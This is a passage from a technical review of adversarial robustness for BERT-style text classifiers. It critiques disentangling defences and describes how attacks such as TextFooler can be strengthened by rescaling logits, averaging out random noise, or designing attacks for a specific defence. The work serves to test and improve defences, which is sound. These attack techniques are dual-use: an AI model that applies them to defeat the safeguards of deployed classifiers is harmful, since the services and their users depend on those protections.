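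Most of the advantage over FreeLB appears only when the independence term is present, so the results do not support Zheng and colleagues' claim that most of the improvement comes from the projection. Their results without the projection are identical to those of FreeLB in the main comparison, so that version also lacks the independence term. The projection without the independence term gains 6.6 points over FreeLB on IMDB and 4.1 on AG News, but loses 2.9 on SST-2.

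Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars either. Chance is unlikely to explain a 37-point difference unless training sometimes fails outright, but it could more easily explain the 12-point difference on AG News.

A more serious doubt is whether the penalty term works by making the two parts independent. BERT can reduce the penalty to zero by making the discarded part constant, since a constant is independent of everything. The term would then reinforce the reconstruction loss and compress the vectors into a few dimensions. BERT can also bring the penalty close to zero by shrinking all its vectors, which has the same effect as making the kernel very wide.

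Work on images gives another reason for caution. *IB-RAR* (2023) describes earlier defences that use the Hilbert–Schmidt criterion in place of mutual information in an information bottleneck. One of them, HBaR, applies the criterion to all hidden layers and improves both robustness and clean accuracy. The criterion can evidently help even when a network has no separate robust and non-robust parts.

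Another image experiment is more favourable to separation. *Disentangled Representation Learning with Transmitted Information Bottleneck* (2023) reports an ablation on handwritten digits in which adding a disentanglement term greatly improved performance under attack, though not to the level of the full method.

### Non-robust features predict the label

The ablations test whether the penalty helps. Whether the ignored part contains non-robust features is a separate question. Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires such features to predict the label on unmodified data, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), a later paper on image classifiers, keeps this requirement. The three defences use other criteria for the ignored part. DTRL trains it to predict whether a text is adversarial, DisIB's is meant to hold what is irrelevant to the label, and Subspace Defense discards directions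 along which unmodified texts hardly differ.

The meaning can shift within a single paper. Zhang and colleagues first call non-robust features "highly predictive", then propose to remove them by filtering out "task-unrelated information", which by definition does not help predict the label.

If a swappable word is the only clue to the sentiment of some reviews, a representation that keeps all information about the label has to keep that word, and a defence that removes it must lose clean accuracy. The three defences lose very little clean accuracy, so they probably remove few such features.

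More often, a review will express its sentiment both through the swappable word and in other ways. Keeping all the label information then does not require the word, but it does not rule it out. *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* defines the ideal representation T of an input X with label Y by

I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y).

With two equally common labels, T contains exactly 1 bit of information about the text, the label. The equation fixes the amount of information but not where in the text it comes from, so a network that relies on a single swappable word can satisfy it as well as one that uses the whole review.

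Training can fail to remove a brittle feature even when removing it would improve the objective. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) built a toy problem with two labels, +1 and −1, and two numerical features. The first feature lies between 0 and 10 for one label and between −10 and 0 for the other, so its sign always matches the label. The second lies between −1 and 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. An attacker who can move a feature by 1 can always reverse the sign of the second feature, but can reverse the sign of the first in only about 10% of cases.

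An ideal bottleneck would use only the first feature, since the second adds nothing to the prediction. The trained bottleneck used both, and shifting the second feature alone caused errors. Korshunova and colleagues suggest that the training procedure, the approximate objective or the competition between its terms may be responsible, but they did not establish the cause.

The hypothesis may also cover only some attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. A defence might remove such blind spots by smoothing the classifier, without separating any features.

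### The best case for the defences

A defender of DisIB could reply that irrelevant information can make a useful feature brittle. Let s be the sentiment of a review, +1 or −1, and let g be an irrelevant detail that is also +1 or −1 and that an attacker can change. Suppose the classifier relies on

f = s + 2g.

On average, s·f is 1, so f predicts the sentiment. But f is non-robust, because the attacker can always choose g so that s·f is 1 − 2 = −1. Moving g into the second part leaves the classifier with only s, which the attacker cannot change. In this case, removing irrelevant information does remove a non-robust feature.

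Ilyas and colleagues note that their definitions allow such combinations. They argue that the non-robust features in their image experiments must be different, because a classifier trained on combinations like f would not have worked on normal photographs. None of the three defence papers includes an equivalent experiment on text, so these combinations may be common in text.

A different argument supports DTRL and Subspace Defense. Ilyas and colleagues note that an ordinary classification loss does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, while a loss computed under attack can. Both defences use attacks in training, DTRL through adversarial texts and Subspace Defense through worst-case changes to word vectors. The attacks can therefore provide the signal that identifies non-robust features, and the independence penalty only has to keep those features out of the part of the representation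 that the classifier uses.

This argument needs a stronger condition than the one DTRL trains for. For example, an attack on 500 positive and 500 negative reviews could give each positive review the robust vector of a negative one, and vice versa. The set of robust vectors would be the same before and after the attack, so a robust vector would carry no information about whether its text is adversarial. But the classifier would get every review wrong that it previously got right.

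If the robust vectors within each class looked the same before and after an attack, the classifier would be equally accurate on natural and adversarial texts. But DTRL's discriminator does not compare texts class by class. Even a version that did would protect only against attacks similar to those that produced the training texts.

### What plots of the vectors can show

Zhao and Mao, Xu and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues illustrate their methods with t-SNE, a technique that draws long vectors as points on a plane, keeping near neighbours together where possible. Earlier work had shown that t-SNE preserves round, well-separated clusters, but *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the strength of the clusters in the original data cannot always be inferred from the plot. In one example, the plot shows two distinct clusters although the original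 points are almost equally far from one another. In another, a single badly placed point hides two real clusters. Clear clusters in a plot may therefore be real, but the plot alone does not prove it.

Zhao and Mao plotted 300 MR sentences and their attacked versions. They considered 63 combinations of seven iteration counts and nine values of perplexity, a setting that controls how many neighbours count as near. They describe the published plots as "cherry picking".

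Even these plots show only partial separation. The robust vectors are grouped by sentiment, but also by whether the text is natural or adversarial, which the second part was supposed to encode instead. Zhao and Mao acknowledge that the clusters of robust and non-robust features tend to overlap.

Xu and colleagues plotted only the robust vectors, for 520 MR sentences, so the plot contains no information about the second part. They write that DisIB separates positive from negative sentences completely, while the plain bottleneck does not. Both models have a clean accuracy of 84.2% on MR, so about 82 of 520 unseen sentences should be on the wrong side. The plot may therefore show training sentences, or its colours may be based on the model's own predictions.

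Two such separate plots cannot establish independence, because they don't show which first vector goes with which second vector. Shuffling the second vectors among the texts would destroy any dependence between the two parts but leave both plots unchanged.

The papers also highlight the words that most influenced individual predictions, but interpret these highlights in opposite ways. Xu and colleagues count it as a success that DisIB concentrates on words such as "perfect" and "failed". Zhao and Mao praise DTRL for relying on most of the words in a sentence, because replacing a single word can easily fool a classifier that depends on it.

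### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Dependence between the two parts has to be measured after training, using a network that played no role in the training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers with the aim of preventing an opposing network from predicting writers' demographic information from the representations. By the end of training, the opposing network's predictions were no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the finished representations was substantially more accurate.

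*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same problem, even with a simple logistic regression as the new classifier. The opposing network reduced how much could be recovered, but not to zero. DTRL and DisIB train their discriminators in a similar way, and neither paper reports how dependent the two parts were afterwards. *Subspace Defense* gives no such figure for its own criterion.

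*Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) offers a model for a better test. It varies only the weight of the adversarial loss on an artificial dataset and measures the resulting mutual information with two different estimators. An equivalent experiment for text could start with DTRL on MR and proceed as follows:

1. Train the same model with the independence penalty at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. Keep the encoders, the noise, the training texts and the number of steps identical. At weight 0, the second encoder still learns its own task and the discriminator still trains, but the discriminator no longer affects the encoders.
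2. Add a control in which a penalty on the length of the vectors replaces the independence penalty. This shows whether any similar restriction would help as much.
3. Repeat each setting with ten random seeds, and choose all other settings on separate validation texts.
4. Run TextFooler afresh against every model, on the same 1,000 test sentences and with the same limits.
5. Freeze each model and train a new, larger discriminator to tell matched from shuffled pairs of vectors. Make the comparison within each class, because two parts that both predict the label are dependent for that reason alone.
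6. Train a classifier on the second part alone. If this part holds non-robust features in the original sense, the classifier should beat guessing on unmodified texts and do worse than guessing under attack.

The number of seeds matters because results can differ between runs of the same setting. When Korshunova and colleagues trained bottleneck models on small photographs with ten seeds per setting, some runs collapsed to guessing. The rest all had clean accuracy above 90%, but their accuracy under the strongest attacks varied widely between seeds. If repeated runs of a text defence had a standard deviation of 3 points, ten seeds per setting would measure the difference between two settings to within about 3 points, and three seeds to within about 7. Confirming an effect as small as the 1.9 points from DisIB's second line would take at least 20 seeds.

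Xu and colleagues took about six minutes to attack DisIB with TextFooler on 1,000 MR sentences. At that speed, attacking the fifty models from the first step would take about five hours. The same design would work for the other two defences. IMDB would be the best dataset for testing Subspace Defense, since the defence's independence term had the largest effect there.

If increasing the penalty's weight lowers the measured dependence between the model's two parts and raises accuracy under attack, and the control penalty does not help as much, the separation probably caused the improvement. If accuracy rises while dependence stays the same, the penalty is helping in some other way. If dependence falls but accuracy does not rise, the model has separated its two parts in a way that has little to do with what the attack exploits.

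## Attacking the defended model again: unseen attacks, calibration and randomness

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, so a defender has to attack the model again under conditions that the original test left out. Three checks are useful: running unseen attacks (those that supplied no training texts), rescaling the model's output probabilities before an attack, and averaging out any random noise in the model. Zhao and Mao, and Xu and colleagues, ran unseen attacks on their own disentangling defences, but neither paper reports either of the other checks.

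### Attacks absent from training

DTRL was trained on texts altered by TextFooler and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug. Zhao and Mao also tested it against four attacks not used in its training. The table shows accuracy under each attack, with the source of its substitutions in brackets.

| Test set | Model | IGA (counter-fitted vectors) | PWWS (WordNet) | PSO (HowNet) | TextBugger (words and misspellings) |
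|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | BERT | 8.6% | 9.3% | 5.8% | 24.4% |
| | DTRL | 27.5% | 24.6% | 7.7% | 26.6% |
| SST-2 | BERT | 12.1% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 28.2% |
| | DTRL | 13.9% | 20.3% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| SNLI | BERT | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| | DTRL | 5.5% | 6.2% | 7.9% | 7.8% |

On MR, DTRL gained 18.9 points over BERT under the genetic attack IGA and 15.3 under PWWS, compared with 14.9 under TextFooler. Under particle swarm (PSO) it gained only 1.9 points, and the attack still succeeded on 91% of the sentences that DTRL had classified correctly.

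The source of the substitutes may explain part of this pattern. TextFooler and IGA both use counter-fitted vectors, so IGA tends to insert the kind of words DTRL was trained on, while HowNet supplies many others. But a shared source does not guarantee protection, since the gain on SST-2 was only 1.8 points under IGA, compared with 13.4 under TextFooler.

All twelve differences favour DTRL. But with roughly 1,000 test texts per dataset, the choice of texts could explain six of them, including all three under PSO. Zhao and Mao ran these attacks only on BERT and DTRL, so the results do not show whether plain adversarial data augmentation would have transferred just as well. When Xu and colleagues retrained DTRL and attacked it on MR with PWWS, its accuracy was only 5.5 points higher than BERT's. Under TextBugger, its accuracy was 25.4%, lower than BERT's 31.3%.

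DisIB trains on no adversarial texts, so every attack is new to it. Of the attacks Xu and colleagues tried, the gradient-based A2T differs most from the others. It succeeded on 32.7% of the MR sentences that DisIB had classified correctly, but they give no figure for undefended BERT, so we don't know how much DisIB helps against this attack. TextFooler succeeded against DisIB about 63% of the time, which makes A2T much the weaker attack even though it has access to gradients. A2T used about 22 queries per sentence and TextFooler 169, which suggests that A2T tried far fewer substitutions.

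Attacks of this kind all use the model's outputs to test substitutions. A defence that makes the probabilities uninformative can weaken all of them at once without making the classifier any harder to fool, so adding more such attacks does not remove this weakness.

### How extreme confidence hides the search signal

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a label a probability of 0.9. Researchers call the scores that enter the softmax function logits. Dividing them by a number T, the temperature, changes the confidence:

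P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T),

where l_c is the logit of label c and the sum runs over all labels. A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, and a low one pushes the largest towards 1. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier's answers do not change.

Suppose a classifier gives the invented review "A charming film with a clever script" a logit of 40 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The probability of "positive" is then 1/(1 + e⁻⁴⁰), which differs from 1 only in the eighteenth decimal place. The table shows what an attacker would see after deleting single words, with and without dividing the logits by 20.

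| Text submitted | Logit of "positive" | Probability, T = 1 | Importance, T = 1 | Probability, T = 20 | Importance, T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 40 | 1.000 | – | 0.881 | – |
| Without "charming" | 30 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.063 |
| Without "clever" | 36 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.858 | 0.023 |
| Without "film" | 39 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.005 |

At T = 1, every word appears unimportant. If the program stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers, the probability is indistinguishable from 1 until the difference between the logits falls below about 17. TextFooler would also reject a swap that reduced that difference from 40 to 25, because the stored probability would not fall, so it could succeed only with a single swap that had a very large effect. At T = 20, the attack can again rank words by importance and combine several small changes.

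An underconfident classifier causes the same problem. With logits of 4 and 0 and a temperature of one million, the probability of the chosen label is 0.500001. Any change that does not flip the label affects only the last few digits of this probability, where rounding errors can hide the effect.

### Rescaling the outputs restores the attack

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested this on several datasets and models. Their main results are for DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT, on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the same collection as MR. They made an ordinary model overconfident by lowering its temperature after training. This changed none of its answers, so any apparent gain in robustness had to come from disrupting the attack's search.

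Raina and colleagues also found that overconfidence can arise by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition, produced models that were almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. They traced this to a step that rescales gradients to a fixed length during training. Adding the same step to ordinary training and to PGD adversarial training had the same effect.

To undo it, they chose the temperature that best matched the model's confidence to the correct labels on a validation set. They then ran each attack on the rescaled model and tested the resulting texts on the original one. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after this step.

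| Model | Average confidence | TextFooler | TextFooler, rescaled | PWWS | PWWS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 97.1% | 17.8% | – | 20.4% | – |
| Same model, made overconfident | 99.98% | 54.4% | 17.8% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Ordinary training, rescaled gradients | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% | 53.0% | 21.4% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% | 61.1% | 23.1% |
| PGD, rescaled gradients | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% | 64.5% | 25.2% |

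Overconfidence alone tripled accuracy under TextFooler, and choosing a better temperature removed the whole gain. PGD without rescaled gradients had 19.9% accuracy under TextFooler and 26.7% under PWWS, so both versions of PGD had little real robustness.

Overconfidence hindered BAE much less, raising accuracy under this attack only from 31.4% to 37.7%. This is possibly because BAE often inserts a word with a different sentiment, so a single swap can change the label without the probabilities to guide it.

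Ordinary calibration barely changed the underconfident model's accuracy under DeepWordBug, which was 32.2% before and 31.5% after, compared with 20.1% for the ordinary model. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug lowered accuracy the most on validation texts, and using that temperature reduced accuracy to 22.0%. This search is slower than ordinary calibration because each temperature requires a new round of attacks.

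An outside attacker can rescale the outputs only with access to the logits or very precise probabilities. If a service rounds its probabilities to 1.00 and 0.00, the small differences between outputs are lost. A label-only attack still works, because changing the temperature does not affect the labels. Raina and colleagues also found that adversarial texts made for the ordinary model reduced DDi-AT's accuracy, though by less than rescaling did.

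Defenders have their own model's logits, so they can easily run the basic check. High confidence alone does not show that a gain is false. When Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 during training, the logits had to be further apart for the model to fit the labels. After calibration, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8%, compared with 18.8% for the same training at normal temperature, so some of the benefit of training the classes further apart was real. Clean accuracy fell by one point.

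The disentangling defences may need this check. Zhao and Mao show three SST-2 sentences that fooled BERT after TextFooler had altered them. DTRL classified all three correctly with a confidence of 1.00, before and after the changes. These are selected examples, and BERT was nearly as confident about the unaltered sentences, so they only hint that the check is needed.

The concern with DisIB is that its large training noise, which forces the robust vectors of different labels far apart, may also produce extreme logits, especially if the noise is switched off when the model classifies new texts. TextFooler needed more queries against DisIB than against BERT, but this does not show whether DisIB's robustness is real, because an attack that fails for any reason works through more of its list. Raina and colleagues name the manifold defence of Nguyen and Luu as another method that researchers should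 examine for false robustness.

### Noise without disentanglement

Random noise can also disrupt the search. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvFooler, which adds a small amount of Gaussian noise to a classifier's internal vectors each time the classifier processes a text. AdvFooler needs no training and does not separate features.

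An attacker who deletes a word now sees the effect of the deletion plus the difference between two random disturbances. Hoang and colleagues show that, for small noise, the importance score is approximately normally distributed around its original value. Its spread grows with the amount of noise and with how sensitive the output is to the internal vectors. In one news item, "Airlines" was the most important word for plain BERT, but with noise the attack ranked "Yesterday" first. Such misrankings lead the attacker to waste queries on words that hardly affect the output.

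Hoang and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset, using the limits on changed words, similarity and queries proposed by Li, Xu and colleagues. The table shows the results for TextFooler.

| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 95.1% | 36.8% | 60.9% | 317 |
| | BERT + AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 45.9% | 701 |
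| IMDB | BERT | 92.1% | 11.9% | 87.2% | 439 |
| | BERT + AdvFooler | 91.9% | 49.1% | 47.3% | 2,759 |

Noise also helped InfoBERT, which already had an information bottleneck. Adding AdvFooler raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 47.5% to 64.8% on AG News and from 25.3% to 51.7% on IMDB. Since noise alone can produce gains this large, researchers need to control for it before attributing a noisy bottleneck's robustness to its choice of features.

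Miscalibration does not explain the effect. Hoang and colleagues found that adding noise changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy only from 3.9% to 2.3% on AG News and from 6.3% to 6.9% on IMDB.

AdvFooler adds noise at every layer, while DisIB adds it only after the encoder, which limits the comparison. Hoang and colleagues found that adding noise to early layers was more effective than adding it to late ones.

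### Averaging repeated queries

An attacker can recover the average importance score by submitting each text repeatedly and averaging the results, because the noise leaves that average almost unchanged. Suppose that deleting a word lowers the true label's probability by 0.02 and that noise gives each query a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two single queries then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.07, which hides the drop. Averaging 50 queries for each text reduces this standard deviation to 0.07/√50 ≈ 0.01, making the drop detectable. Halving the remaining error would take four times as many queries.

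This approach is a form of expectation over transformation, in which an attacker uses a randomised model's average output instead of a single output. Hoang and colleagues tested it in an appendix, first with the original query limit and then with a limit ten times as high. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Model and attacker | AG News, TextBugger | AG News, TextFooler | IMDB, TextBugger | IMDB, TextFooler |
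|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary attack | 35.2% | 36.8% | 9.2% | 11.9% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% | 42.4% | 49.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, same limit | 72.2% | 70.2% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the limit | 40.5% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

The appendix gives 40.7% instead of 49.1% for the ordinary TextFooler attack on IMDB. This is probably a copying error, because 40.7% is the main results' figure for BERT-Attack.

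With the original query limit, averaging made the attack less effective because repeated queries used up the limit. With the higher limit, averaging removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News. On IMDB, it removed only 11% of the gain under TextBugger and 21% under TextFooler.

The remaining gain on IMDB has at least two possible explanations. The attacker may still have averaged too few queries, since a single word usually matters less in a long review and its effect is harder to detect through the noise. Hoang and colleagues do not give the number of repeats. Alternatively, the noise may make the classifier somewhat more robust. Its average answer for a text depends on a neighbourhood of internal vectors, so a text that only just crosses the decision boundary may no longer fool it.

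A test with HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients, partly supports the second explanation. HotFlip reduced plain BERT's accuracy on AG News to 37.7%. When the attacker ignored the noise and targeted the underlying model, AdvFooler classified 48.3% of the texts correctly, by majority vote over five runs. The noise restored the right answer for roughly a fifth of the texts on which the attack on BERT had succeeded. The test did not include an attacker who knew about the noise, who could make further substitutions to move a text well beyond the boundary.

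Noise can also hinder attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. One misleading label can make such an attack stop in the wrong place while it is restoring the original text. Hoang and colleagues report that accuracy under a label-only attack rose from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. They again used a majority vote over five runs to decide whether each altered text fooled the model. The attacker could also use repeated votes during the search, but this would take more queries.

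### A control for noisy bottlenecks

A defender can average out the noise inside the model so that the attacker doesn't have to repeat each query. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) did this in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* when they tested RSMI, which adds noise to the hidden layers and masks words. RSMI normally takes a majority vote over several noisy predictions. For the robustness tests, they averaged the logits instead, because votes would have hidden the small changes in confidence that TextFooler and PWWS rely on.

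They also tested a simpler defence that masks words at random and averages the model's predictions over the masked copies. The table shows attack success rates for different numbers of copies.

| Words masked | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 82.6% |

Using more masked copies makes the model's answers steadier, but the attack also succeeds more often. Moon and colleagues conclude that the main effect of random masking was to obscure the attack's search. Masking four words chosen by their gradients, without randomness, gave an attack success rate of 81.3%, almost the same as random masking with 50 copies.

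The same control would suit DisIB and the plain bottleneck. Xu and colleagues leave open whether DisIB's noise stays on after training, but submitting one text twice would settle it. If the probabilities differ, noise is present. A tester could then proceed as follows:

1. Run TextFooler against the model as supplied.
2. Average the probabilities over 50 noise samples per query and run the attack afresh. In DisIB the noise enters after the encoder, so the encoder runs only once per text and only the small decoder has to repeat its work.
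3. Switch the noise off and attack again.
4. Calibrate the temperature for each version and repeat the attacks.
5. Submit every successful text several more times, because a noisy model sometimes gives a wrong answer by chance.

If accuracy under attack stays about the same throughout, the defence is unlikely to owe its robustness to confusing the search. A sharp fall in the second step would suggest that noise had misled the attack. A fall only in the third step would be different, because the averaged model may gain real robustness from smoothing. DTRL needs the same test if its encoders sample their vectors, as Zhao and Mao's description suggests. The linear projection in *Subspace Defense* adds no noise, so the temperature check is more relevant to that method.

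### Attacks built for a particular defence

Rescaling and averaging adapt an existing attack to a known obstacle, but an attacker who knows more about the defence can design an attack specifically for it. Against DTRL or DisIB, for example, an attacker with access to the model could ignore the probabilities and choose substitutions that move the robust vector towards the average vector of another label. Softmax rounding would not affect this search. Against *Subspace Defense*, the attacker could choose substitutions that move the text's vector along the directions the projection keeps.

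Attacks designed for a particular text defence seem rare, even in recent work. Xu and colleagues used standard attacks in their 2025 tests. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which presents a detector of adversarial texts, uses four attacks from TextAttack: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and a stricter version of TextFooler. Standard attacks make results easier to compare, but they were not designed to exploit a new defence's weaknesses.

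Research on images has gone further in analysing attackers who know about the noise. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) studied a defence that adds Gaussian noise to each query. They found that its strength depends on α, the ratio of the defender's noise to the size of the attacker's test changes. Their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (α + 0.71)², so raising α from 1 to 4 increases the bound by a factor of about 7.6.

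Attackers can respond by making larger test changes, but these give a less accurate picture of the model. Raising their size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased one attack's failure rate on ImageNet photographs from 5.1% to 22.8%. Attackers have less freedom to adjust the size of word substitutions, because they must replace whole words. For a noisy text bottleneck, the comparable ratio is between the size of the noise and the distance a typical substitution moves the vector.

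Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has only a limited effect on their defence. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, are more sceptical of random defences and argue that determined attackers can average out the noise or make more queries. Their own defence, for image classifiers, contains no randomness. It keeps the top label but changes the probabilities so that they lead the attacker in a poor direction. Averaging cannot undo this, and rescaling with a single temperature probably cannot either, but a label-only attack does not use the probabilities.

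### The value of making attacks slower

A defence that only slows the search can still be useful. Qin and colleagues, like Javeri and colleagues, treat the need for more queries as a practical benefit, because attackers of online services often have a limited budget. Hoang and colleagues make the same argument for AdvFooler. Their results support it, because the averaging attacker did worse than the ordinary one under the original limit. AdvFooler also added only 2.6% to the time BERT took to classify the IMDB test set.

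The benefit depends on where the model runs. If an attacker repeated each of TextFooler's 169 queries against DisIB 50 times, attacking one short film review would take 8,450 queries. An online service could charge for them or block them, but an attacker with a copy of the model could make them in about 18 seconds at the speed Xu and colleagues measured.

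## Comparing with other defences, across papers and on larger models

Many defences that compete with DTRL, DisIB and Subspace Defense do not disentangle the representation. Some retrain the classifier on altered inputs, some clean up a text before classifying it, and others aim to prove that no permitted substitution can change the classifier's prediction.

### Training on altered texts and word vectors

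Adversarial data augmentation doesn't slow down the finished classifier, but the defender has to attack the training set first and guess which attack to prepare for. Estimates of the benefit differ widely. When Li, Xu and colleagues compared defences in 2021, augmentation raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, found almost no benefit from their version on the same dataset, with TextFooler's success rate falling only from 81.8% to 80.9%.

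Adversarial training on word vectors needs no ready-made attack. For a text with word vectors X and label y, it minimises the loss L after the most harmful small change δ:

average of max L(f(X + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Training finds δ in several steps. Each step moves δ by a fixed length α in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then shrinks δ if it is longer than ε. FreeLB works this way, and TA-VAT is a variant that treats each token separately.

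ASCC keeps each changed vector within the region spanned by a word and its synonyms, so "film" may become a mixture of "film", "movie" and "flick". This is closer to a real substitution, but it requires a synonym list. In tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, ASCC's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 39.0% when trained with the attacker's list and 28.2% with a different one.

They also found that the usual limit ε = 0.01 is far too strict. Removing it raised FreeLB's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 30.5% to 45.8%, and PGD's from 21.8% to 45.2%. Without the limit, δ can grow to a length of about tα after t steps, so the number of steps determines how far training searches. With 30 steps, their version, FreeLB++, reached 51.5%, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than plain BERT's. Each step adds a forward and backward pass through the model, so training takes more compute.

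FreeLB++ does not separate features, so a disentangling defence that beats FreeLB with the strict limit does not necessarily beat adversarial training in general.

### Rewriting, masking and denoising

Gupta and colleagues put a rewriter in front of the classifier and leave the classifier itself as it is. Their method, ATINTER, trains the language model T5 to turn texts altered by TextFooler back into the originals. The training pairs include the intermediate versions from each attack, so the rewriter learns to undo partial changes too. It also learns to return natural texts unchanged.

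ATINTER reduced TextFooler's success rate from 81.8% to 27.0% on AG News, but only from 95.2% to 76.0% on SST-2. A larger rewriter works better. The average success rate of five attacks on SST-2 was 78.1% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters and 54.1% with one of 3 billion. Rewriting is slow, though. ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier.

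*Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DDM, a method that hides suspicious words instead of rewriting them. During training, DDM inserts mask markers at the start of each text, equal to 20% of its length. When it classifies a new text, it replaces the 20% of tokens that were rarest in the training data with the same marker. Attacks often insert rare words, so this removes many of the substitutions. On SST-2 under TextFooler, accuracy was 4.6% for plain BERT, 30.4% with markers inserted only in training, 41.7% with masking only on new texts, and 63.3% with both.

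These results probably overstate DDM's robustness. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of finding suspicious words and counted how many altered tokens each one caught. In 15 of 16 combinations of attack and dataset, the total number of altered tokens is almost the same for all three. For example, TextFooler altered about 3,510 tokens in the SST-2 texts with each method. Attacking each version of the defence separately would have produced different changes, so all three were probably tested on the same texts, altered in advance. An attacker who could query DDM would soon find that only common substitutes survive the masking.

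*DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cleans the internal vectors instead of the text. It adds a layer between the encoder and the output layer and trains it to predict random noise. For each new text, it makes ten noisy copies of the encoder's output, removes noise from each in five steps and averages the results. The encoder runs only once, so this takes less computation than classifying ten altered texts. Adding DiffuseDef to FreeLB++ raised accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News and from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB. DiffuseDef draws new noise for every query, so some of the gain may come from disrupting the attack's search, as with AdvFooler.

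### What a certificate promises

An attack tries only a small part of the permitted texts, whereas a certificate covers all of them.

Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if its score is above 0, and one review scores 2.0. Suppose also that the defender can prove that replacing any one word with a permitted candidate lowers the score by at most 0.3, whatever the other words are. If the review has six replaceable words, the score can fall by at most 1.8, so the review will still be classified as positive. With ten candidates per word plus the original, this proof covers 11⁶ = 1,771,561 texts. With seven replaceable words, the possible fall is 2.1 and the proof fails, although there may be no text that fools the classifier. The share of certified texts is therefore a lower bound on accuracy against a perfect attacker.

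Interval bound propagation calculates such limits layer by layer. It starts with the range of values that each number in a word's vector can take across the candidate set, then calculates a range for every later number in the network. The ranges quickly become too wide because the method doesn't track how the numbers are related. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

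Training a network to keep these ranges narrow substantially lowers its accuracy. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025), it reduced the clean accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB from 89.1% to 77.6%.

SAFER, the method of Ye and colleagues, treats the model as a black box, so it works with any architecture. It makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with randomly chosen synonyms, classifies the copies and combines the predictions. The copies made from a text and from an attacked version of it overlap heavily, which limits how far the combined predictions can differ. However, SAFER has to run the classifier many times per text.

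SAFER's certificate for 87.35% of IMDB reviews covers only substitutions from Ye and colleagues' own synonym table. When Li, Xu and colleagues attacked SAFER using TextFooler with words from a different source, its accuracy on IMDB was 39.5%. Their set-up also differed, as they averaged the scores of only 16 random copies. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the certificate does not cover words from outside the table.

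On AG News, they compared this averaging with a majority vote. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaged scores and 78.6% with a majority vote. They prefer averaging in robustness tests, as do Moon and colleagues, because voting hides the signal that guides the attack's search.

### Growth bounds and the word "certified"

Bouri and Saoud propose a cheaper kind of bound. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and each input number j, an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with that input. If an attacker changes the inputs by δ, then

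|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ·|δⱼ|,

with the sum running over all input numbers j. Training adds the sum of all entries of M to the loss, so the network learns to react less to its input. One pass through the IMDB training set took 25 seconds for the LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval bound propagation, and clean accuracy did not fall.

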